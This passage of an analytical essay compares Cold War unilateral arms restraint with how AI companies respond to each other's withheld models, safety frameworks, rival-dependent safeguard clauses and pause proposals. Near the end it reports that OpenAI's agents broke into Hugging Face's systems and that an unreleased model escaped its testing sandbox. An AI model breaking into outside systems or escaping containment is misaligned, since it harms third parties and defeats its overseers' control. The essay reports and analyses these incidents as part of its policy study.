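In a speech at American University on June 10, 1963, Kennedy said the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK’s Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, calls this a unilateral halt to testing, but the pledge was conditional and left the United States free to test underground. American scientists carried out 47 tests that year. Unlike the earlier moratorium, the pledge covered only tests that each side could detect from a distance.

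The Soviets stopped jamming American radio so that their citizens could hear the speech, and printed it in full in their newspapers. Within ten days the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. Within seven weeks they and Britain had completed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Over the following months, Bunn writes, both superpowers announced cuts in military spending and in the production of material for nuclear weapons, and modest troop withdrawals from Central Europe. They consulted informally before each step but verified none of them, an approach Khrushchev called "a policy of reciprocal example".

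In "The Kennedy Experiment" (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a real-world test of the theory behind GRIT, Osgood's plan for small unilateral concessions. He found that the Soviets had answered American gestures with gestures of their own. He thought the thaw slowed that autumn because the Americans stopped taking new steps. West Germany was objecting, an election was approaching, and the public was hoping for more than the administration wanted. The Belfer Center essay on Kennedy's strategy says Etzioni overlooked further initiatives under President Johnson.

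The dates make it harder to give the speech credit. The Soviets had last tested on December 25, 1962, more than five months before Kennedy spoke, and Khrushchev had already agreed to host the new talks that Kennedy announced in the speech. The Soviets had rejected a similar partial ban in August 1962, but between then and the treaty, the Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments and the Soviet Union's quarrel with China worsened. A Chinese delegation was in Moscow for failing talks while the Western negotiators were there to finish the treaty. Wang (2020), in a thesis on American policy toward the quarrel, notes that the treaty made it worse.

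Neither side gave up much. Etzioni himself pointed out that the United States had just finished a large series of tests and needed time to study the results. Khrushchev responded to the speech by announcing that the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers, which missiles were already making obsolete. To get the treaty through the Senate, Kennedy promised his military chiefs a vigorous program of underground tests. Both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

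The speech probably did help. Khrushchev told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that it was the best by any president since Roosevelt. But both governments already had reasons to want the agreement, which ended radioactive fallout from their tests without slowing the development of warheads.

### Nixon gives up biological weapons

President Nixon announced on November 25, 1969, that the United States would unconditionally abandon biological weapons. By the end of 1972 the government had destroyed its stocks as reporters watched and was converting its weapons laboratories to other uses. The Soviet health minister toured some of the former weapons buildings in August 1972 and complained that his visit had been superficial.

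Britain had proposed a treaty banning biological weapons everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971. American and Soviet negotiators removed the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site verification. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

Leitenberg (2014) reports in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its program at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The program came to include 40 to 50 facilities, at least seven or eight of them factories that could together start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Supporters of disarmament cite Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons as the origin of a treaty that bans an entire class of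 weapons, while skeptics cite the Soviet program as proof that rivals exploit restraint.

There are two reasons to doubt the skeptics' view that the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program because the Americans had ended theirs. The Soviet Union started its program in about 1928, when no other country had one, and the KGB told its scientists that the Americans had never stopped. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, reports that every former weapons scientist he and Leitenberg interviewed on the subject had attended briefings about a secret American program that the Soviet Union supposedly had to match. The heads of the intelligence services probably knew this was false, but many of the officials and officers below them may have believed it.

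The United States encouraged this belief. The FBI and the US Army had been using a double agent to mislead the Soviets about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, the agent passed on claims that the biological program was continuing in secret. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggested in their 2012 history that these false stories may have led the Soviets to expand their anthrax program. Two years later Leitenberg concluded, from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists, that the stories had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. If the stories did have an effect, American restraint failed to influence the Soviets because they thought the program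 still existed.

Zilinskas finds much of the explanation inside the Soviet Union. Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics for decades, leaving Soviet biology far behind. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the leadership, wanted money for the new techniques of genetic engineering. Colleagues credited him with saying that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". His main ally was Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological weapons. Smirnov had to overcome defense ministry officials who thought a nuclear power didn't need such weapons. Zilinskas thinks Nixon's decision may have strengthened these doubters, but they still lost the argument.

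The best evidence that the Soviet Union exploited the other side's disarmament is that secrecy was part of the appeal of its biological weapons program. Adversaries have no defenses against a weapon they don't know about, and a country that has given up biological weapons and trusts a treaty is more likely to be unprepared. The generals also worried about China, which had a huge population and had fought Soviet troops on the border in 1969. Nobody can say how much each motive counted, because the military's records are still closed and the scientists who talked to historians did not have the clearance to know why their superiors had acted.

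The United States gave up biological weapons that worked but that it could do without. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a reviewer notes that secret American trials had shown that these weapons could kill on a mass scale. Nixon's suggestion that they had little military use was therefore misleading, and may have been meant to discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheap substitute for the atomic bomb. The United States could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Leitenberg adds that the delivery systems the Soviets developed for biological weapons could reach Europe and China but not the continental United States.

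The more serious consequence was false confidence in the treaty. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the Soviets blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after the director of one of its institutes defected in October 1989. A treaty with inspections might have revealed it sooner, if the Soviets had been willing to sign one.

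The United States did gain something by ending its program, because Soviet researchers could no longer draw on new American work. According to Leitenberg, almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed work already visible in the American program before 1969. He also describes careless American publication of weapon designs. The treaty also gave Western leaders grounds to protest. They pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, but Gorbachev denied that the Soviet program existed. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes internal documents in which Soviet leaders debated how to cover it up. President Yeltsin admitted to the program in 1992, but three Russian military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

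The Soviet program would probably have grown even if the United States had kept its weapons, and its supporters would have had one more argument for it. Soviet behavior seems to have been close to fixed. Even so, Nixon's decision was reasonable, because the United States didn't need the weapons whatever the Soviets did. But it was a mistake to assume that the Soviets would keep a promise nobody could check.

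### The pause that Washington did not match

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He set the pause to expire at the end of the year unless the United States joined. The United States didn't join, but he extended the pause several times. In 1986 the United States carried out 14 tests and the Soviet Union none. The Soviets resumed testing on February 26, 1987, about three weeks after the first American test of that year, and had carried out 23 tests by the end of the year.

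President Reagan's officials called the pause propaganda. The Soviet Union had carried out 27 tests in 1984 to America's 18, so it could pause without losing much. They also said the United States could not adequately verify a ban. In 1986 the Soviets let American scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, install seismometers near the main Soviet test site. This weakened the objection about verification but didn't change the policy, because the administration had other reasons to test. It was developing new warheads and researching missile defenses, and it held that a country that relied on nuclear weapons had to keep testing them.

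The pause did influence other Americans. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for a year for all but the smallest tests, provided the Soviets held back too. It dropped the measure in October, when Reagan was about to meet Gorbachev in Reykjavik and didn't want to appear divided from Congress.

Over a longer period, Gorbachev's restraint may have made him more believable. The National Security Archive's *Last Superpower Summits* (2017) summarizes the view of historians Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton that the summits of 1985 to 1991 greatly reduced each side's sense of threat, although old preconceptions led both sides to miss chances for further arms cuts. But Gorbachev made many other concessions in those years, and nobody can separate the effect of the test pause from the effect of those concessions.

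### Eight days in 1991

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. Koch (2012), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, counts about 1,700 such warheads in Europe and another 400 in the United States. Bush also removed tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use in battle, from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. The next day, American bombers came off constant alert for the first time in over thirty years.

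A small group of officials had prepared all this in three weeks without consulting Moscow. Bush invited the Soviets to take similar steps but didn't make his own cuts depend on their response, and he proposed no inspections. Hours before the speech he telephoned Gorbachev, who said his answer was positive in principle. The two then agreed on what Bush would tell the public about the Soviet reaction.

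Gorbachev gave his full response on October 5. The Soviet Union would eliminate its nuclear artillery shells, short-range missile warheads and nuclear land mines, remove tactical weapons from its ships, and take 503 intercontinental missiles off alert. Some of his offers were empty, because the bombers he took off alert were not routinely on alert and the submarines he retired were already due to be retired. Yeltsin added further cuts in January 1992. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, estimates that the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons.

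Both governments had other reasons to act. Hard-liners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and several Soviet republics with nuclear weapons on their territory were about to become independent, so both governments feared losing track of warheads. The American military was also glad to be rid of many of the weapons. Nuclear weapons on ships complicated port visits, and Colin Powell, the country's top general, considered nuclear artillery shells troublesome and irrelevant. The Senate had already voted against funding three missile programs that Bush canceled.

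The American step still seems to have made a difference. Koch suggests that the republics were more willing to hand their warheads to Russia if it was going to destroy them under a reciprocal arrangement with the United States than if it might add them to its arsenal. Acting first also meant that Bush did not have to wait for a treaty. Negotiations on long-range weapons had taken almost a decade, and he argued that starting talks on short-range weapons would only keep those weapons in place. Some Pentagon officials thought formal negotiations gave each side a reason to hold on to weapons it might trade. Waiting for the other side to agree can therefore delay cuts that both sides want.

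Russia's reports on its progress became less informative over the years and then stopped, and several Russian officials now deny that the pledges are still binding. The American officials Koch interviewed still considered the initiatives a success, because they had been prepared to make the cuts alone and had not expected such a full response.

The exchange was also less one-sided than it looks. Bush was taking up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier (National Security Archive, *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts*, 2016).

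### Why rivals matched some steps and not others

During that telephone call, Gorbachev also asked Bush to act on nuclear testing, and Bush said the United States was reluctant. On October 5 Gorbachev declared a one-year halt to Soviet tests. The United States kept testing until September 1992, when it stopped because Congress had passed a moratorium. Both kinds of restraint involved the same two leaders in the same fortnight, so trust between them can't explain why only one brought a quick response.

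What differed was how much the other side would have to give up. The table adds this sixth case to the five.

| Restraint | What the other side would give up by matching it | Could it check? | What the other side did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test halt, 1958 | A lot until the American series was over, then less | Partly | Joined after seven months |
| American halt to atmospheric tests, 1963 | Little, since it could test underground | Yes | Completed a treaty within seven weeks |
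| American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | A program with powerful supporters | Barely | Signed a treaty and secretly expanded |
| Soviet test halt, 1985 | Tests it wanted for new weapons | Mostly | Kept testing |
| American cuts in tactical weapons, 1991 | Weapons it was afraid of losing control of | Barely | Made similar cuts within eight days |
| Soviet test halt, 1991 | Tests its government still wanted | Mostly | Kept testing for almost a year |

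It would be circular to conclude that a rival had little to lose by matching just because it matched. In some cases there is separate evidence. The attempted coup and the breakup of the country gave the Soviets obvious reasons to fear losing control of their warheads. The Reagan administration had argued for nuclear tests long before Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests. The evidence about Soviet biological weapons is much weaker because it comes mainly from scientists who did not make the decisions.

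Verification didn't decide the outcome in most of these cases. The United States and the Soviet Union made their largest cuts in 1991 without inspections, while Reagan continued nuclear testing in 1986 even though better seismometers had made a test ban easier to verify. Verification matters most when a government has a strong reason to cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons, but such a government may also refuse to accept it.

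Restraint often worked by giving arguments to people inside the rival's government. Gorbachev's test halts helped members of Congress who wanted a test ban, though they did not persuade Reagan or Bush. Congress eventually ended American testing, after the Soviet Union's collapse had made the case for new warheads much weaker. Nixon's decision may have helped the Soviet officials who doubted the value of biological weapons, but those officials had less influence than Ovchinnikov and Smirnov.

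In the most successful case, both governments wanted to get rid of the weapons, as in an assurance game. Bush gave up shells that his own generals disliked, which was a weak signal of his intentions because a hostile president might have done the same. But Gorbachev mainly needed an American move that would make his own cuts easier to defend at home and in the republics. A concession that gives up little can be enough when a rival wants to stop and is looking for an opportunity.

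### How far the cases apply to AI

These episodes can't show how often restraint works. Rivals matched it in two of the original five cases, 1963 and 1991, or 40%. Counting the 34 months without tests after 1958 as a success raises the figure to 60%. Bunn also mentions President Biden's pledge not to conduct anti-satellite missile tests that create debris. Scores of countries had joined by 2023, but Russia and China had not, and adding that case would lower the 40% to 33%. Historians also pay more attention to dramatic episodes than to small gestures that nobody noticed. The cases also aren't independent, since Kennedy had the Soviet tests of 1961 in mind when he chose a pledge he could monitor from a distance.

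AI companies would find it harder than the superpowers did to match each other's restraint. Governments save money when they cancel weapons. Bush's defense secretary, Dick Cheney, estimated that the three canceled missile programs would have cost $20.2 billion over their lifetimes. A company that holds back a model loses revenue, and its customers can switch to a competitor the same day. The United States also had more than 21,000 warheads at the end of 1990, so it could destroy 2,100 and still deter an attack, while a company with a lead of a few months has no comparable reserve.

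A pause in AI development would also be harder to verify and quicker to reverse than a pause in nuclear testing. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test on the other side of the world, but a training run may look from outside like any other data center work. The Soviets needed months to prepare their 1961 tests, while a company that kept its computers and staff could resume training within days.

The Soviet biological program is the closest of these cases to AI. It used civilian institutes as cover, and its scientists wanted the same techniques for medicine and agriculture. After a stockpile was destroyed, the knowledge of how to make another remained. For most of the program's life, it was hard to discover mainly because outsiders could not enter the laboratories or talk to their staff.

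## How AI companies have responded to each other's releases and safety rules

AI companies have several times held back a model they could have released. What their rivals did next is easy to date but harder to explain, because the rivals were also responding to customers, governments and advances in the technology.

### Models that companies held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable news articles from a short prompt. The company withheld the full model in case people used it to mass-produce disinformation or spam, and published only a version about one-twelfth the size. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

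OpenAI knew that others could reproduce GPT-2, but it withheld the full model at first, hoping to give researchers time to discuss the risks. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had built a copy, then decided not to release it after talking to OpenAI. In August, about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, two graduate students at Brown University released a full-size copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September.

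Anthropic had a working version of its first model, Claude, by mid-2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The Atlantic later reported that rumors of an Anthropic chatbot had circulated inside OpenAI before its leaders decided to launch. If the rumors influenced that decision, Anthropic's restraint may have had the opposite of its intended effect. Because Anthropic kept its decision to hold Claude back private, OpenAI could see that a competitor had a product nearly ready but not that it had chosen to wait. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

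Google, too, had given the public little access to LaMDA, a chatbot it showed in 2021, mainly because an unreliable chatbot could damage its reputation. After ChatGPT appeared, the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". The newspaper later described plans for a "green lane" to speed up reviews of whether products were fair and ethical, and to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept. Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March.

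This is strong evidence that one company's release can make another both faster and less careful. Google may have been responding as much to the demand ChatGPT revealed as to the threat from OpenAI, but either way, OpenAI's choice changed Google's behavior. Neither Google's restraint nor Anthropic's had kept OpenAI from releasing a chatbot. A decision not to release something can stay secret for months, unlike a popular release, which everyone notices within days.

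OpenAI considered this kind of reaction before it released GPT-4. In the system card, a document describing the model's risks, it used the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that a release would intensify racing, lower safety standards and speed up the arrival of more powerful AI. It asked expert forecasters how different ways of launching GPT-4 would affect this risk. They predicted that waiting another six months or launching more quietly would reduce it. OpenAI had already spent eight months on safety work and did not wait the extra six. It released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, the same day Anthropic released Claude.

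OpenAI treated its rivals as influenceable when it assessed the risk of releasing GPT-4, then released it anyway. The forecasts can't show what a delay would have achieved. Google was already working on Bard, so delaying GPT-4 might have slowed Google's next model without changing its decision to release a chatbot.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but released it only to selected partners, through a program called Project Glasswing. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offered the model to an approved list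 of organizations and called the approach "deliberately cautious" in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Google, which competes with Anthropic, also helped carry out the restricted release by offering the model to selected Google Cloud customers.

A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for defending computer systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* called the release a direct response to Project Glasswing. OpenAI planned to give access to thousands of verified defenders, while Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to 11 organizations. But OpenAI had already started its verified access program in February, as Willison (2026) noted in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, so it was not simply copying Anthropic.

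By early May, tests suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), OpenAI limited a version with fewer guardrails to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, to the public (mythos.one's *Claude Mythos Release Date and What We Know So Far*).

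Other strong models then came with restrictions or new safeguards. In September OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the highest level of cybersecurity danger under the company's own rules, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described the stronger safeguards this required. At the end of the month, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public (Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a trusted-access scheme called the Fairwind Program.

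Anthropic's example may have made restricted access more respectable, but the companies also shared a reason to adopt it, because all of them were building models that could help attackers. Nobody outside Google can say whether it would have released Argon freely if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview freely. Matching the restriction also required little sacrifice, because companies could keep developing the restricted models, just as the United States and the Soviet Union could keep developing nuclear weapons after banning atmospheric tests. OpenAI nearly matched Mythos Preview within about a month, so the restriction gave defenders a head start without noticeably slowing AI development.

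### How safety frameworks spread

A frontier safety framework describes which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what its developer will do before continuing. Anthropic published the first on September 19, 2023, and promised to pause if its models became more dangerous before its safeguards were ready. OpenAI followed on December 18 (AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*), and Google DeepMind on May 17, 2024 (AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*).

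Four days later, at a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI published a framework or a draft around that deadline. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had helped develop the idea of such frameworks. By late 2025, its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies that had published one. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments, some after the summit. Other signatories, including Mistral AI and Samsung, were not on the list.

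AI companies' safety policies contain direct evidence of copying. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) states in a footnote that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and in another that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for which dangers to track. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies among the work that informed it. Anthropic (2026) describes wanting rules for managing AI risks to be "exportable", and other companies have adopted parts of its policy.

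Copying explains the frameworks' content better than their timing. Half of the twelve companies METR lists published theirs around a deadline they had agreed with governments, whereas the dates would probably have been more spread out if companies had simply been learning from Anthropic. Governments were also paying attention when the earlier frameworks appeared. Before its first AI safety summit in November 2023, Britain asked leading companies to publish their safety policies and recommended a process much like Anthropic's.

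Laws have since made frameworks harder to abandon. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released that May, is designed to meet the California law and the European Union's code of practice, and draws on METR's proposal. Anthropic also has a separate document for legal compliance, while Google has kept a single framework, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI. GovAI says the companies' frameworks provided a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic may therefore have influenced some rivals mainly through governments, which made a voluntary practice mandatory.

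Shared staff and professional ties probably mattered most at the beginning. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. In May 2023, four months before Anthropic's policy, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several other organizations published a joint paper on testing models for extreme risks. The first three companies therefore already shared much of the idea, and OpenAI might have written a framework even if Anthropic hadn't. These ties are less likely to explain why Amazon, Naver and G42 wrote frameworks too. Some well-known moves between companies also came too late to matter. Jan Leike, for example, left OpenAI for Anthropic in May 2024, when both already had frameworks.

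Most likely, a small group of researchers developed the idea, Anthropic was the first to make it company policy, and governments got most of the other companies to adopt it. The count of twelve shows only how many companies published a document. A company can easily copy the format while setting a higher threshold for danger or promising weaker safeguards.

### Rules that depend on what rivals do

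Some safety frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a rival is less careful. Anthropic had such a clause before OpenAI did. From October 2024, a footnote in its policy covered the case of a rival reaching a dangerous capability without equivalent protections. Anthropic wrote that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, so "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". When it revised the policy in February 2026, however, Anthropic described the old version as applying regardless of what other developers did.

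In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself a similar option in its safety framework. If it could confirm that a rival had developed or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the next day. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)).

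In its current framework, from April 2026, Google wrote that some of the framework's measures would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". In the February 2025 version, Google went further and warned that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

| Policy | What a rival does | What the company may do | Conditions |
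|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Reaches a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards against that danger | Confirm the facts, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
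| Google, April 2026 | Offers the public an equally capable model with few safeguards | Count its own release as adding little risk | Judge the remaining risk acceptable |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Gets close to building a highly capable model without a strong argument that it is safe | Go ahead without meeting the standard it recommends for the whole industry | Carry out its own safety plan and publish reports on risk |

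OpenAI's clause has the strictest conditions. But elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI tells its safety advisers to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" when they decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough, without attaching the same conditions. A careless rival could therefore make an OpenAI release look more acceptable, and OpenAI wouldn't have to announce that it had lowered its requirements.

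Google can also treat the protection of a model's weights (the learned numbers needed to copy it) as adequate if it matches the security of similar models elsewhere, whereas OpenAI's safeguards must still be better than its rivals' when it relaxes them. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) recommended minimum security levels for the whole field and noted that its own practices might exceed them.

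Anthropic no longer promises to meet its most ambitious safety standards regardless of what its rivals do, because it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, in two situations. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It also promises to try to match any better safety measure a competitor adopts, if it can manage to do so, but not necessarily to delay in the meantime.

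These promises do not require Anthropic to pause when it has no clear lead and one close competitor is careless, though Anthropic's policy is to strongly consider pausing in that case. One careless company is enough to release Anthropic from its second promise, even if all the others are careful. Anthropic changed its policy because of a prediction about its rivals. It wrote that the situation it feared, a pause by one developer alone, had "not yet arisen".

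### How several clauses could loosen every company's rules

When a company applies a safety clause based on how much risk it adds beyond what rivals' models already pose, it treats those rivals' safeguards as fixed. This can be reasonable for a single decision, because making one company's model refuse protects few people if criminals can already get the same dangerous help from another model. But the reasoning goes wrong if rivals later change their safeguards or are reasoning the same way.

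Suppose four companies have equally capable models, and criminals always use the one with the weakest safeguards. Three of the models block 90% of dangerous requests and the fourth blocks 50%. The three careful companies could each cut their protection to 60% without making anyone less safe, because criminals would keep using the fourth model. But if the fourth company then improved its protection to 95%, criminals would switch to the other three models, which would block only 60% of dangerous requests. They would have blocked 90% if the three companies had kept their original safeguards.

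At that point, each of the three could correctly say that tightening its own safeguards would achieve nothing unless the other two did the same. They would have created this assurance game by relaxing their rules. OpenAI's clause doesn't require it to restore its safeguards if the rival improves. Anthropic's policy is better in this respect because it would require Anthropic to match its competitors once they all had strong protections, although only for highly capable models.

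Misjudging a rival's safeguards could make matters worse. Companies keep many details of their safeguards secret so that attackers can't use them. Suppose two companies each block 90% of dangerous requests, but each underestimates the other's rate by five percentage points and sets its own one point above that estimate. Both rates would fall to 86%, and if they repeated this, to 82% and eventually to 70% after five rounds. Each company would believe throughout that it was the more careful one. OpenAI's requirement to confirm a rival's safeguards rigorously is meant to prevent such errors, but it works only if the rival provides enough information.

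Clauses like these can also encourage caution. Anthropic promises to match careful competitors only if all of them have a strong safety argument. This gives a rival some reason to prove that its models are safe, especially if it is the last company without such an argument. If several companies lack one, each may conclude that improving alone would not bind Anthropic to anything.

### The race to the top

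Amodei thinks competition can also make companies more careful. He writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited chose it because of some responsible practice. When they accept, he asks them to "tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". He reports that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He has sometimes seen the same effect with customers and the media.

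This mechanism can work even if rivals don't care about safety or trust Anthropic, as long as they want to hire the same researchers. It should work best for practices that outsiders can see and that cost less than losing good staff. It gives a company much less reason to delay a profitable model, because the delay could cost more than losing a few hires.

Amodei has a better view of recruitment than almost anyone, but he also has an interest in believing that Anthropic improves its rivals. He gives no examples of practices that spread this way, so outsiders can't check whether rivals were already planning them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice that had little to do with their decision. The rejected company may then overestimate how much recruits care about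 that practice.

OpenAI recently followed Anthropic in working with outside evaluators. Two months after Anthropic promised evaluators permanent access, OpenAI began a pilot with four outside groups, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Recruits may have helped bring this about, but the White House had also called for similar steps across the industry during those two months, and OpenAI was under pressure after its agents broke into another company's systems in July.

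Google's framework offers some evidence that companies don't always follow a rival that loosens its rules. Two months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Google raised its recommended security for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. It also added a lower set of danger thresholds so that it would start managing some risks earlier. Rijo (2026, *Google raises security to level 2+*) found that this version of the framework was still the newest in late September. Google may have been working on these changes long before Anthropic's announcement, so they are weak evidence about how it reacted.

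As Amodei concedes, leading speeds up the whole field, but it also lets Anthropic pull other companies more strongly toward safer practices. The net effect depends on the size of each. ChatGPT's release shows that the acceleration can be large, but the benefits of spreading safer practices are harder to measure.

Mowshowitz objects that when Anthropic races to build superintelligence in order to lead on safety, it draws its rivals into racing on both. He says a company can also set an example from second place or from a tie for first. Amodei agrees that the strategy works to some extent from behind, though less powerfully. His case for leading therefore depends on the extra influence of first place being worth more than the extra speed it causes. Mowshowitz also thinks the safety practices at the "top" of the safety race are still badly inadequate. If he is right, rivals could copy everything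 Anthropic does and still build systems that nobody can control, sooner than they would have without the race.

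## What rivals did when an AI company called for a slowdown

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI suggested that a better-than-even chance of success within two years might be close enough.

Such a promise could ease the pressure to race, because a careful leader would have no reason to fear being overtaken by OpenAI. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful and whether it is close, which leaves the kind of loophole that Schelling warned about. In 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed with Anthropic about safety, but OpenAI kept competing with Anthropic.

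In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading lab paused. Within the six months, Google said it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4, and Anthropic released Claude 2. Elon Musk signed the letter the same month he registered his own AI company. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he also criticized the letter, so the letter probably wasn't the reason.

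Labs ignored the letter, but it was a request from outsiders. No competitor restrained itself, so the episode can't show how labs would have responded if one had. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, and compares studying the dangers of AI with 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

### Offers and requests in the summer of 2026

In January 2026, Amodei wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would continue. In June his company took a softer position. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems. It warned that recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors, might arrive before most institutions were ready.

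Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Several well-funded labs in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and someone would have to decide what would start and end the pause. A pause by one lab was "achievable immediately" but would accomplish much less, because it would only change who was in front.

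Anthropic's commitment was conditional, and nobody could yet meet the condition because the systems for verifying a pause didn't exist. Anthropic promised to help develop them. Until they existed, the offer required nothing of Anthropic, and rivals could learn little from it about what Anthropic would do. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that the company had filed confidential paperwork for a share offering the week before.

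In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research deliberately. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they made no promises about their own companies. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing such tools without waiting for the government.

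The statement showed each company that senior people at its competitors shared its worries. In an assurance game, that knowledge can matter as much as a promise.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI was the first leading AI company to announce that it had stopped some of its training. In July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on August 18 that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed environment for testing models. Axios described a two-week pause that covered only some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

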